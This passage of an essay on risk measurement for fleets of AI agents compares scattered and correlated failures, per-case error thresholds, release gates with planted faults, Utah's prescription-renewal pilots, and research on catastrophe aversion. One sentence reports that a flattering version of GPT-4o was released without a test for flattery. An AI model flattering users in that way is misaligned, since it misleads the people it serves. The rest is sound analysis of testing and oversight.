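Measuring loss in money avoids some of these choices. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, another chapter of the engineering textbook, explains that any measurable quantity can replace the number of deaths. Engineers call the graph an FD curve when its horizontal axis shows financial damage, and the area under it is the expected loss per year. Measuring risk by economic loss is an established practice, and *An overview of quantitative risk measures for loss of life* includes such measures among the about 25 it reviews.

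An FD curve needs no minimum level of harm, because a trivial error adds little damage. However, it doesn't show how many people an event affected. One business's loss of a database worth €400,000 appears at the same point as a loss of €40 by each of 10,000 customers.

For agents, it would be better to count the customers' losses and the company's together on the loss axis. Under the bank rule, a company adds up only its own costs, such as compensation, lost revenue and extra staff, and the threshold is €100,000. A customer's loss is left out unless the company pays for it, so a company that refused every claim would look safer than one that compensated people. Refunds that are too high and refunds that are too low should both add to the total, since one customer's windfall doesn't help another who was underpaid.

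Some harms have no useful price. TU Delft gives the example of a flooded wetland, where the area under water may be a poor guide to the damage because the land can recover quickly or slowly. Bad advice is also hard to price because the harm depends on what the customer did next.

### Two fleets with the same average

The choice of event matters a lot, even for simple fleets. Fleet A and Fleet B are the two agents from the opening example, which each handle 10,000 cases a day. Fleet A's errors are independent, while Fleet B's all fall on one random day in 1,000.

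| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per day | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation per day | 3.2 | 316 |
| Average errors per year | 3,650 | 3,650 |
| Standard deviation per year | 60 | about 6,000 |
| Chance of a year without errors | practically zero | 69% |

Both fleets average 3,650 errors a year. Fleet A's total falls between about 3,530 and 3,770 in 19 years out of 20. Fleet B's total is never near the average. The fleet makes no errors in 69% of years, 10,000 in 25% and at least 20,000 in the other 5% or so.

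If each fault counts as one event, Fleet A has 3,650 events of size 1 each year, because every error has its own cause. Fleet B has 0.365 events of size 10,000 a year, about one every 2.7 years. The table below compares their F-N curves with two limit lines. Both lines have a height of 3,650, chosen for illustration so that Fleet A just touches them. No regulator has proposed this value. All figures are events per year.

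| Errors in one event | Fleet A, by fault | Fleet A, by day | Fleet B, either way | Line 3,650/n | Line 3,650/n² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 3,650 | 365 | 0.365 | 3,650 | 3,650 |
| 10 or more | 0 | 198 | 0.365 | 365 | 36.5 |
| 100 or more | 0 | practically 0 | 0.365 | 36.5 | 0.365 |
| 10,000 | 0 | practically 0 | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.0000365 |

Both fleets touch the line with a slope of 1, Fleet A at one error and Fleet B at 10,000. Fleet A also touches the line with a slope of 2, but Fleet B meets that line at 100 errors and exceeds it by a factor of 10,000 at 10,000 errors. To comply with the steeper line, Fleet B would have to fail only once in about 27,000 years, or keep its current failure rate but affect no more than 100 customers each time. This arithmetic doesn't show whether Fleet B is really that much worse.

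Measuring losses in euros gives the same result. If each error costs €40, Fleet A has 3,650 losses a year of €40 each, and Fleet B has 0.365 losses a year of €400,000 each. Both fleets lose an average of €146,000 a year, and both curves touch the line 146,000/d, where d is the loss in euros.

Counting errors by day changes the result for Fleet A. It makes at least ten errors on more than half of all days, which puts it above the steeper line by a factor of about five. The agent is the same as before, and its errors are still unrelated and count as one event only because they happened on the same day.

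The refund fault that lasted six weeks shows the opposite effect. Suppose a company has one such fault a year. This counts as one event of size 3,360 if we count by fault, or 42 events of size 80 if we count by day. Size times frequency is 3,360 either way, so the fault stays just under the line with a slope of 1. It exceeds the steeper line by a factor of about 3,100 when counted by fault, but only 74 when counted by day.

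Splitting an event into k equal parts multiplies its frequency by k and divides its size by k. On a line with a slope of 1, these changes cancel out. On a line with a slope of 2, the split makes the event look k times better. A regulator who wanted a steep line for AI agents would have to define an event very precisely, because companies would gain a lot by splitting events.

### Why a small correlation matters

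Real fleets lie between A and B. Correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how strongly two cases tend to fail together. It is 0 if there is no linear link between them and 1 if they always fail together.

To see its effect on a whole fleet, let X be 1 for a case that fails and 0 for a case that doesn't. The day's errors are the sum of N such numbers. The variance of a sum, which is the square of its standard deviation, equals the variances of all its parts plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. If every case fails with probability p, each part has a variance of p(1−p), and there are N of them. Each pair has a covariance of ρ·p(1−p), and there are N(N−1) ordered pairs. Adding these up gives

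Variance = N·p(1−p)·[1 + (N−1)·ρ]

When ρ = 0, the bracket equals 1 and the formula gives Fleet A's standard deviation of 3.2. When ρ = 1, the bracket equals N and the formula gives Fleet B's standard deviation of 316. If the correlation differs from pair to pair, the formula still holds with ρ as the average correlation.

Small correlations matter because there are so many pairs of cases. A fleet with 10,000 daily cases has almost 100 million ordered pairs, so the bracket grows quickly.

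| Correlation | Chance that a second case fails if one has failed | Standard deviation of daily errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 3.2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.11% | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 32 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 100 |
| 1 | 100% | 316 |

With a correlation of 0.01, an engineer who finds one failed case and picks another at random from the same day has an almost 99% chance of picking a success. Failures therefore look unrelated, yet the fleet's daily errors vary ten times as much as Fleet A's.

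As a fleet handles more cases, its daily error count becomes more predictable relative to the average if errors are independent, but hardly more so if they are correlated. With a million independent cases a day, the average is 1,000 errors and the standard deviation is about 32, or 3% of the average. With a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation is about 3,160, more than three times the average, which is nearly the same ratio as for 10,000 cases.

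### What "more catastrophic" means

A larger standard deviation is a rough sign of bunching. Economists use a stricter test, the mean-preserving spread, which moves probability from middle outcomes to extreme ones in both directions while keeping the average the same. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) uses it to define when one distribution of deaths is more catastrophic than another. The two must have the same average, and the more catastrophic one must score no better under any concave function, meaning one whose slope never rises, so that each further death counts at least as heavily as the one before.

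An equivalent test, which is easier to apply to a fleet, compares each fleet's average daily excess over a threshold of t errors, counting days below t as zero. The more catastrophic fleet has an average excess at least as large for every t. At a threshold of 20 errors, for example, Fleet A's average excess is about 0.003 errors and Fleet B's is 9.98. On a curve counted by day, the average excess is proportional to the area under the curve to the right of t, so for two curves with the same total area, the result depends on how much of that area lies far to the right.

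Bernard and colleagues prove that, for two people whose individual risks stay fixed, the distribution of deaths becomes more catastrophic exactly when the correlation between their deaths rises. The chance that both die and the variance in the number of deaths rise with it. In their example, one person dies with probability 1/2 and the other with probability 1/4. If the risks are independent, both die with probability 1/8 and neither dies with probability 3/8. If the risks overlap as much as possible, these probabilities rise to 2/8 and 4/8.

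To prove this, suppose the chance of two deaths rises by x. To keep the average number of deaths the same, the chance of exactly one death must fall by 2x, so the chance of no deaths rises by x. This moves probability from one death to zero and two, which is a mean-preserving spread. Bernard and colleagues give a car navigation system as an example. It may even out the risks of good and bad drivers, but a bug could make the system fail in every car on the same day.

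The two extremes can still be identified for larger groups. Among fleets whose cases each fail with probability 0.1%, none can be more catastrophic than Fleet B, and the least catastrophic is a fleet that makes exactly ten errors every day, rather than Fleet A. Its correlation would be −1/9,999, the lowest value the formula allows, because a variance can't be negative.

Between the extremes, pairwise correlation is no longer enough. Bernard and colleagues construct two situations with three people in which every pair is uncorrelated and the average is 1.5 deaths. In one, all three die with probability 2/16. In the other, either two people die or nobody does, which rules out three deaths but makes the variance larger. Neither situation is more catastrophic than the other. Variance can rank any two distributions, but the mean-preserving spread leaves some pairs of distributions unranked, as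 Rheinberger and Treich point out.

The gap can be enormous for a fleet. One fleet that handles 10,000 cases a day might fail in 1.1% of them, about 110, on one day in 11 and in none on other days. Another might make about ten scattered errors on an ordinary day but fail in all 10,000 cases on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. Both average about ten errors a day, with a correlation of 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 32, but only the second ever comes close to a total failure. It will probably look like Fleet A for as long as the company exists, and a correlation estimated from a few years of its records would almost certainly be near zero.

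Banks have the same difficulty with loans. *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (2019) considers 100 borrowers who each have a 26.6% probability of default, with a correlation of 1/6 between any two. The number of defaults exceeded only 1% of the time could be anything from 38 to 100, depending on how likely groups of three or more borrowers are to default together. A common model gives 76, but data on pairs of borrowers isn't enough to confirm that figure.

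*Robust Bernoulli Mixture Models for Credit Portfolio Risk* (2024) shows that if cases depend on one another only through a common factor, stronger dependence on that factor makes the total loss a mean-preserving spread of what it was. The proof uses a measure of dependence called the supermodular order, which compares all the borrowers jointly instead of two at a time. For a fleet of agents, the common factor would be the state of the shared software on a given day. A company would then need to know how the fleet's failure rate varies from day to day, including how likely a very high rate is, and this can't be determined from a single correlation.

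## What a per-case error threshold shows and what it misses

Before releasing an agent, a company can test it on a few hundred or a few thousand cases. The share it gets wrong is the per-case error rate, and a per-case threshold is the highest rate that the company or its regulator accepts. Fleet A and Fleet B both have an error rate of 0.1%, so both meet a threshold of 0.1%, even though their F-N curves are very different.

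### Setting and testing a threshold

Utah has published numerical thresholds for AI agents that renew prescriptions. The state waives some licensing rules for 12 months at a time and supervises the companies in return. One of them, Legion Health, renews maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician reviews Legion's first 250 requests before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy, and must agree with the agent more than 98% of the time. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions have gone to the pharmacy, and the agreement rate must exceed 99%. After that, they check only a random sample each month.

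A company may propose its own benchmarks, but the state's AI office and the licensing agency must approve them. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company that misses a benchmark cannot advance. The document also describes a change for Doctronic, whose agent renews nearly 200 common medicines. Doctronic originally had to complete 250 prescriptions in total before physicians stopped checking each one in advance, but it now needs 250 in each group of medicines. Good results with one group can therefore no longer make up for poor results with another.

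Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the agent recommended in Doctronic's first five months. That would fall well short of Legion's benchmark, though the sample was small. The American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone do not show that an agent is safe to use without a physician. If the agent and the physician both overlook a worsening condition, for example, the case still counts as agreement. Utah has nevertheless expanded the programme, and Healthcare Dive's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) reported three new pilots in October.

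Companies also set thresholds for themselves. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes the tests for an in-house marketing agent. Each new build had to complete at least 80% of its test tasks, pass at least 95% of the safety tests and cite evidence in at least 80% of the answers that needed it. Other thresholds limited slow replies and lost context. The gate rejected a build if any result fell below 70% of its target, and builds with smaller misses were sent to the engineers. Maiorano set the 80% task threshold well below the 92–95% that earlier versions had achieved, so that ordinary variation would not block a release.

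A pass is stronger evidence of a low disagreement rate when the test has more cases. To exceed 98% agreement on 250 requests, Legion's agent can have at most four disagreements. If its true disagreement rate were 3%, and the cases were independent, it would still pass about one time in eight. An agent with that rate would almost never pass the second stage, which requires fewer than ten disagreements in 1,000 requests.

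If a test of n independent cases produces no errors, a company can claim with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true error rate is p, the chance that all n cases succeed is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Any higher error rate would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. To claim a rate below 0.1%, the company needs 3,000 cases without an error. Maiorano's largest test had 133 scenarios, so even a perfect score would only support a claim that the rate is below about 2%.

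*AgentAssay* (2026) builds this uncertainty into the release decision. The company chooses a pass rate and the smallest drop it wants to detect. If the results are inconclusive, or the tests cover too little of the agent's behaviour, a person decides.

### The case for looking only at the average

The best defence of a per-case threshold is that it limits average harm no matter how the errors bunch. The expected number of errors in a day is the sum of every case's chance of failing:

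E(errors) = p + p + … + p = N·p

Correlation between cases changes how much the total loss varies from day to day, but not its average. With 10,000 cases a day, an error rate of 0.1% and a cost of €40 per error, the expected daily loss is €400 for Fleet A, Fleet B and every fleet between them.

If a company cares only about average harm, and each error does the same harm whether it happens alone or with 9,999 others, the company needs only the error rate and the number of cases. It doesn't need to estimate correlations between errors or draw an F-N curve, both of which would be expensive and uncertain.

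Criteria for automated driving rely on averages too. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found that both the UN and the EU rules use human driving as the baseline, and that the EU rules give net accident statistics as an example. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) compares the average frequency of each level of injury, including death, with that of human drivers.

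A per-case error threshold still has two problems. A company may measure the average error rate badly, because a short test can easily miss shared faults. And even a perfectly measured average is not enough for people who care how errors bunch. The measurement problem is more basic, since it can mislead even a company that doesn't mind bunching.

### A test on a day without faults

A test before release usually covers one version of the agent under one set of conditions. Let q be the share of all cases that the agent handles while a shared fault is active, p₀ its error rate at other times, and p₁ its error rate during a fault. The true error rate is then

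p = (1−q)·p₀ + q·p₁

If no shared fault is active during the test, the test estimates only p₀. Engineers can find faults already in the tested version, such as a flaw in its weights, if they test the right behaviour. The test misses faults introduced later, such as a bad prompt change or a misconfigured server.

The gap between the error rate found in testing and the true rate can be large even when the fault is mild. For example, a refund agent that handles 10,000 cases a day and gets 0.1% of them wrong makes 3,650 scattered errors a year. If a fault once a year spoils a further 0.8% of cases for six weeks, it adds 3,360 errors. The true rate is then 0.19%, almost twice what a careful test before release would have found.

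For Fleet B, p₀ is zero. A company that tests it on 3,000 cases in a single day has a 99.9% chance of finding no errors. Fleet A has the same average error rate, but the same test would find three errors on average and has only a 5% chance of finding none (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). The company would almost certainly conclude that Fleet B was better. Spreading the 3,000 cases over more days makes this mistake less likely, but only very slowly.

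| How the company spreads 3,000 cases | Chance that Fleet A makes no errors | Chance that Fleet B makes no errors |
|---|---|---|
| All on one day | 5% | 99.9% |
| 100 a day for 30 days | 5% | 97% |
| 10 a day for 300 days | 5% | 74% |
| One a day for 3,000 days | 5% | 5% |

The two fleets give the same results in the last row because a single case each day cannot show whether the other 9,999 failed with it.

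Testing more cases on the same day doesn't help either. Fleet C also handles 10,000 cases a day. On average, half of its errors are scattered and half come from days when every case fails, which happens about one day in 2,000. Testing a million cases on an ordinary day would give a very precise estimate of 0.05% for its error rate, which is half the true rate of 0.1%.

These measurement errors can lead to choosing the fleet that is worse on average. Suppose another all-or-nothing fleet fails completely on one day in 200. It averages 50 errors a day, five times as many as Fleet A, and costs €2,000 a day instead of €400. In a one-day test of 3,000 cases, it would make fewer errors than Fleet A about 95% of the time.

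### Eight years without a fault

The rule of three also applies to days. To show with 95% confidence that shared faults occur on fewer than 1 in 1,000 days, a company needs about 3,000 independent days without one, or a little over eight years. If one fault occurs in that time, it needs about 4,700 days, or 13 years. Having more customers increases the number of cases per day but doesn't shorten the wait.

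In practice, an agent's record builds up even more slowly, because days that follow the same update are not independent. A fault that lasts 30 days counts as one event. A company that updates its agent every two weeks would release more than 200 versions in eight years, and most of the record would describe software it no longer used.

Utah's programme shows how little a short record can establish. After Doctronic's agent had been in use for about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the office had received no notice of a serious safety incident. Ninety days without a reported incident are compatible with a serious fault as often as once every 30 days. Physicians were also still approving every renewal, so they could have stopped a bad batch before it reached patients.

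For rarer events, waiting for a long enough record is impractical. The limit line with a slope of 2 in the earlier example would allow Fleet B to fail completely only about once in 27,000 years, and showing that the fleet meets that limit would take more than 80,000 years without a complete failure.

Nuclear engineers have the same difficulty with reactor accidents. They trace an accident back to the component failures that could cause it, and trace each failure forward to its possible outcomes, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain. A company could reason about its agents in a similar way. For faults that arrive with an update, a simple estimate is

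Faults that reach customers per year = updates per year × share of updates with a serious fault × share of those faults that the checks miss

This replaces one very long wait with quantities that a company can estimate separately.

### Quicker evidence about shared faults

Counts of faults per release would supply the middle term, but few companies publish them. Maiorano is an exception. The gate ran 38 times over four weeks, covering more than 20 internal releases, and found two builds bad enough to reject outright, or about 5% of runs.

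If a company released an update every two weeks, 5% of its updates had a serious fault, and its checks missed one in ten of those, a fault would reach customers about once every eight years. The one-in-ten miss rate is invented, and the 5% is based on only two events in 38 runs. Even if all the runs were independent, the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to about 18%, so a fault could reach customers anywhere from once every 60 years to once every two.

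Maiorano's count has other limits. The agent was still under development, and both rejections came in early runs, so a mature product may have fewer faults. But the count includes only what the gate detected. Both bad builds failed because they cited too little evidence, and without that one measure the gate would have passed them. Maiorano also had a language model grade a sample of answers separately, and it found poor answers the gate had missed.

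Engineers can estimate how many faults the checks miss by introducing faults on purpose. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) did this with a ticket-processing agent, using 60 tickets from each of two datasets. Removing key safety constraints from the agent's instructions cut the share of tickets handled according to policy by 97 percentage points on one dataset and 93 on the other, and the release gate rejected both versions. A subtler change, which biased where the agent sent tickets, reduced the share by 8 and 2 points. The gate rejected those versions too, although a 2-point drop is only about one ticket in 60. A gate that strict might also reject a harmless update by chance.

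If a gate detected all 60 of 60 different planted faults, the rule of three would put its miss rate below 5%. That bound would apply only to faults like the planted ones, and engineers can plant only faults they have thought of. OpenAI had no test for flattery when it released its flattering version of GPT-4o, so it probably would not have planted that fault either. Planted faults also don't show how often real ones occur.

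A company can run the same past cases on the old and new versions of an agent and examine the differences. This can reveal faults that nobody anticipated, as long as those faults change how the agent handles familiar requests. It works best against the faults that would do the most damage. A fault that spoils every case shows up in the first one replayed, and a fault that spoils 0.8% of cases would affect about 24 out of 3,000. A fault that spoils one case in 10,000 would probably go unnoticed, but it would harm few people per day.

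Versions of an agent have to be compared case by case, because an overall score can hide a serious change. In an example from Song's *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), an update raises an agent's overall accuracy from 86% to 91% but makes it do 4% worse on a compliance rule, such as the one against leaking personal data. Song therefore proposes testing each scenario separately and counting it as passed only if the agent succeeds in all of several trials. The agent must pass at least 95% of ordinary scenarios and all scenarios that test safety rules. Song illustrates the method with worked examples but does not measure how many faults it prevents.

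Many changes also happen without a software release. Song points out that a supplier may retire a model version, a colleague may revise a policy, or another department may change its data format. A company that replays cases only when it updates its own software would miss these changes, so it would also have to replay a sample of cases every day.

Even then, replays would miss some faults. A replay that skips the waiting time between messages would not have triggered the bug that made Claude Code forgetful after an hour's break. Replays of single journeys would not have produced the queue of requests that delayed Waymo's cars during the power cut. If engineers replace the real refund tool with a harmless imitation, they cannot find faults in the real one. A recorded customer also cannot answer a new question, so a replayed conversation stops making sense when the new version takes it in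 another direction.

Incident records include faults that tests did not anticipate. Anthropic's reports describe six shared faults that affected the quality of its models or of Claude Code between August 2025 and April 2026. That is far more than one fault in 1,000 days, although each was partial and they affected different products, so a given customer may not have encountered all six. Public records probably understate the frequency, because companies choose what to publish and cannot report faults they never notice. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI incident databases are voluntary and do not share a common format. The databases also don't record how many agents ran without trouble, so nobody can turn their counts into a rate.

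Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report each month how many renewals its agent accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and any complaints or harm to health that it learns of. These figures give both the errors and the number of cases, but a monthly agreement rate would not show whether the errors all happened on one day. If the agent handled 100 renewals a day and got all of them wrong on one day in a 30-day month, the report would show an error rate of 3.3%, the same as if those errors had been scattered across the month. The company would need to record the date and software version of each error to tell the difference.

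Once physicians stop reviewing every renewal, the state will depend on random samples. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes sampling as the final phase for Doctronic, and a law firm's commentary, Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, puts the sample at about 10%. For an agent that handles 100 renewals a day, physicians would review ten, which is enough to reveal a total failure the day it happens if they review them that day. If they reviewed the sample only at the end of the month, the fault could affect up to 3,000 renewals before they found it.

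### What a correct average leaves out

Even if a company knew that Fleets A and B both fail in exactly 0.1% of cases, a per-case threshold couldn't distinguish them. Making the threshold stricter wouldn't help, because at 0.01% a scattered fleet would make one error a day, while an all-or-nothing fleet would fail all 10,000 customers about once in 27 years. To limit large simultaneous failures, the company would need a second criterion for how often they may occur.

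Waymo's release criteria show how hard it is to capture simultaneous failures with rates. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria. One compares predicted collisions per million miles, at each level of severity, with a human benchmark. Another compares improper stops and stranded cars with target rates. The planned size of the deployment affects both assessments, but the paper gives no numerical targets. If 1,000 cars stall, the rate per mile is the same whether they stall on 1,000 different days or all during one power cut, when they can block a city's streets.

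Ziosi and colleagues found that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, usually set capability thresholds instead. These are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, such as when a model could help somebody build a biological weapon. A capability threshold uses ability as a stand-in for risk and does not specify how likely or severe the harm would be. US aviation guidance, by contrast, limits failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one per billion flight-hours.

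*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) had already proposed that companies define limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. It recommended using these limits mainly to help choose capability thresholds, on the grounds that estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to decide releases directly. Under its definition, a limit can consist of several pairs of likelihood and severity, as an F-N limit line does. A capability threshold cannot replace such a limit for a customer-service agent, because Fleet A and Fleet B could run on the same model and have the same abilities.

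## Whether one large failure is worse than many small ones

Fleets A and B have the same error rate, but Fleet B's errors all fall on the same day, and a company has to decide whether it minds that. Someone who prefers the less bunched option when the average harm is the same is catastrophe averse, someone who prefers the more bunched option is catastrophe accepting, and someone who is indifferent is neutral. A limit line with a slope above 1 builds in catastrophe aversion, so anyone who proposes one needs a reason for that aversion.

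Rheinberger and Treich's review gives two travel examples that support opposite conclusions. In the first, the US President and Vice President do not fly together. If each flight has a one in a million chance of crashing, sharing a plane gives a one in a million chance of losing both. On separate planes that chance falls to one in a trillion, but the chance of losing exactly one of them is almost two in a million. The expected number of deaths is the same either way. Flying apart nearly doubles the chance that somebody dies, but it is worth it because the country is far less likely to lose its leader and the replacement at once.

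The economist Thomas Schelling described a family of four who must fly and can choose among four planes. They know one plane is defective, but not which. Each person has a 1 in 4 chance of dying, however the family divides. If they take four different planes, one of them will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 3 in 4 chance that they all live and a 1 in 4 chance that they all die, leaving none of them to grieve. Schelling thought society should encourage them to fly together.

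In both examples, the answer depends on how the people rely on one another, and the same is true for some users of AI agents. A hospital that has one agent check another's prescriptions wants the two to fail at different times. Four friends on holiday would probably rather have a booking agent send all of them to the wrong town than just one of them. But most customers of a refund agent are strangers, so a general aversion to bunched errors needs another argument. The usual arguments are that the public wants it, that fairness supports it, and that harm grows faster than the number of people affected.

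### What people prefer

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones, even when the small ones had a much greater total impact. Rheinberger and Treich looked for this attitude in surveys that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. Of the 19 results they list, 13 point to catastrophe acceptance, three point to catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed.

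Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground. Only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents. According to the review, 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. That figure may be too high, because people rated how far they agreed that the single accident was worse, so anyone who thought the two equally bad would also have disagreed. But only 23% wanted to spend a safety budget on preventing large accidents.

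Slovic and colleagues gave several hundred students a choice between reducing accidents that kill one person and reducing accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large accidents would have cut the expected number of deaths by 10%. Someone neutral about accident size would have chosen to reduce the large accidents.

Some results are weaker evidence about bunching than their labels suggest. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, reported aversion. They asked whether it is better to sacrifice one unnamed person so that 99 others survive, or to let each of the 100 run an independent 1 in 100 risk of death. Of 118 people, 100 approved of the sacrifice. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the gamble. Neither option involves a catastrophe, since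 the gamble would kill more than three people less than 2% of the time. The question therefore resembles a choice between Fleet A and a fleet that makes exactly ten errors every day, and neither option resembles Fleet B.

The same goes for another of Keller and Sarin's questions. A health officer has enough serum to give either a weak dose to all 100 people on an island or a strong dose to the 50 who live in the north. The weak dose would leave everyone with a 10% risk of death. The strong dose would leave the northerners with a 5% risk and the untreated southerners with 15%. All but one of the 53 people asked chose the equal split. The review counts this as catastrophe acceptance, because the equal split makes the death toll more variable. But the standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with the equal split and 2.96 with the unequal one, a difference too small to notice. People who chose the equal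 split nearly always also called it fairer, and fairness is the more likely reason for their choice.

Studies of officials and studies that ask about nuclear power show clearer signs of aversion to large accidents. Hubert and colleagues asked 22 senior French administrators to match a 1 in 10 chance of an accident that kills ten people with equally acceptable risks of larger accidents. An official with no aversion would accept a 1 in 100 chance of 100 deaths or a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths instead. The administrators' answers showed strong aversion, though they were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking of their duties. In a traffic safety study by Carlsson and colleagues, about 40% of Swedish administrators wanted to avoid large accidents, about 40% wanted to avoid small ones, and the rest had no preference.

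Momal (2014), in *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, collected 37 questionnaires from staff of IRSN, the French nuclear safety institute. Respondents stated how much the probability of a reactor accident must fall to make its risk, for example, ten times smaller. A risk-neutral person would answer ten. At most 30% gave neutral answers throughout, and the rest mostly wanted a larger reduction, especially for the worse of two accidents. The line of equal risk in Farmer's 1967 diagram has a slope of about 1.5, while the non-neutral answers for the worse accident imply a slope of 2.5 or more. But respondents found the questions extremely hard, and many seem to have applied a rule such as squaring the number. None of the questions involved comparing one large accident with many small ones.

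Aversion to large accidents also depends on the type of hazard. Itaoka and colleagues found it when people chose between energy policies that included a nuclear accident with thousands of deaths. Rheinberger found the opposite for road accidents. People in that study weighted an accident with n deaths by roughly n^0.84, so 100 deaths in one crash counted about as much as 48 separate deaths. Rheinberger and Treich attribute the contrast to dread and control, since a nuclear accident is rare and beyond an individual's control, while driving is familiar.

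The wording of a survey question can reverse the answers. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a 1 in 3 chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. When the problem described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the certain result. When it described the same outcomes as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. Druckman later described both deaths and survivors, and 43% chose the certain result. A company that surveyed its customers about Fleets A and B could probably get either answer by describing the outcomes as customers served or customers failed.

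Experiments with real money avoid hypothetical answers, but the sums are small and no lives are involved. Friedl and colleagues found that people would pay more to insure against a loss that might affect them alone than against one that would also affect others. Rohde and Rohde found that people preferred their chances of a gain to be independent of other people's. Together these results suggest that people mind a loss less if they share it. A customer with a wrong refund might feel less singled out if everyone else had one too. Other experiments, in which one player chooses between shared and separate outcomes for two people, show no clear preference.

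In a game by Milinski and colleagues, six players with €40 each had to put in a total of €120 over ten rounds, or face a 90% risk of losing everything they had left. Only half of the ten groups raised the money. This result is better evidence about trust between players than about attitudes to catastrophe, because each player hoped that the others would pay.

The surveys don't support the claim that the public wants a steep limit line, but they are also poor evidence that large failures matter less. One explanation for catastrophe acceptance is numbing, which makes it hard for people to feel that 1,000 deaths are ten times as bad as 100. A regulator has no reason to copy that. People in Rheinberger's study also said that planners should answer for repeated small accidents but treated a rare large one as chance. Treating a large failure in Fleet B as chance would be a mistake, since somebody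 wrote the bad prompt or released the bad update.

### What fairness supports

Regulators who want to avoid catastrophes often also want to spread risk evenly, but Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) showed that these aims conflict. A preference for risk equity means wanting people's chances of death to be more equal when the expected number of deaths stays the same. Keeney proved that anyone who has this preference and judges risks by the number of deaths must also prefer an uncertain number of deaths to a certain number equal to its expected value, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion.

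The reason is easiest to see in the variance. If people's risks are independent, the variance of the death toll is the sum of p(1−p) over everyone, or

Variance = (sum of p) − (sum of p²)

The sum of p, which is the expected number of deaths, does not change. Making the risks more equal lowers the sum of p², so the variance rises. In Hammerton's question, sacrificing one person is as unequal as possible and has zero variance, while sharing the risk equally gives a variance of 0.99.

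For a large fleet, the conflict exists but is tiny. Suppose a refund agent gets 0.2% of cases wrong for 5,000 Spanish-speaking customers and none for 5,000 English-speaking ones. Equalising the rates at 0.1% raises the standard deviation of daily errors from 3.159 to 3.161, compared with 316 for Fleet B. No company should leave one group with worse service to avoid such a small increase.

Keeney's result also assumes that risks are independent, which they are not when agents share software. Bernard and colleagues return to their example of two people with independent risks of 1/2 and 1/4, and equalise the risks at 3/8 each. The effect depends on how likely the two are to die together. If they never die together, the result is less catastrophic than before. If they always die together, the chance of two deaths triples from 1/8 to 3/8. If the chance that both die stays at 1/8, the distribution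 of deaths does not change. A regulator can therefore make risks more equal and also make simultaneous deaths less likely, provided the change makes people's fates less correlated.

Fleets A and B present no such conflict. Every customer of either has the same 0.1% risk, so the two fleets are equal in the chances they give people. Fleet B is better on equality of outcomes, because on any given day its customers are all served well or all served badly, whereas Fleet A leaves ten people worse off than the rest.

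Economists study these intuitions with social welfare functions, which are rules that combine everyone's wellbeing into one score. The economist Peter Diamond proposed a test with two people and a coin, in which a survivor counts as 1 and a dead person as 0. In the first case, both live on heads and both die on tails. In the second, the coin decides which one lives. In the third, the same person always lives and the other always dies. The expected number of deaths is one in every case. The scores below use a square root where a rule needs a curved function, and higher scores are better.

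| Rule | Both share one fate | The coin picks the survivor | The same person always survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up wellbeing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Give priority to people with poor prospects | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Give priority to people who end up badly off | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Penalise unequal outcomes | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Penalise bunched deaths | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last rule is averse to catastrophe. It takes the square root of the total number of survivors, so the second survivor adds less than the first. It also scores choosing who dies by a fair coin the same as dooming one particular person. The fourth rule, which the economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed, scores an outcome by the level of wellbeing that would be equally good if everyone had it, and it ranks the shared fate higher.

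*The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2012) explains why the first three rules are neutral. Each rule scores people one at a time and adds up the scores, so a death counts the same whether the person dies alone or with thousands of others. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies expected deaths by a value per life, is neutral for the same reason. None of the rules the paper examines satisfies both catastrophe aversion and risk equity.

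An averse rule counts each further error for more than the last. One awkward consequence is that the value of correcting one customer's refund depends on how many other customers suffered errors the same day, even if those errors are unrelated to the refund.

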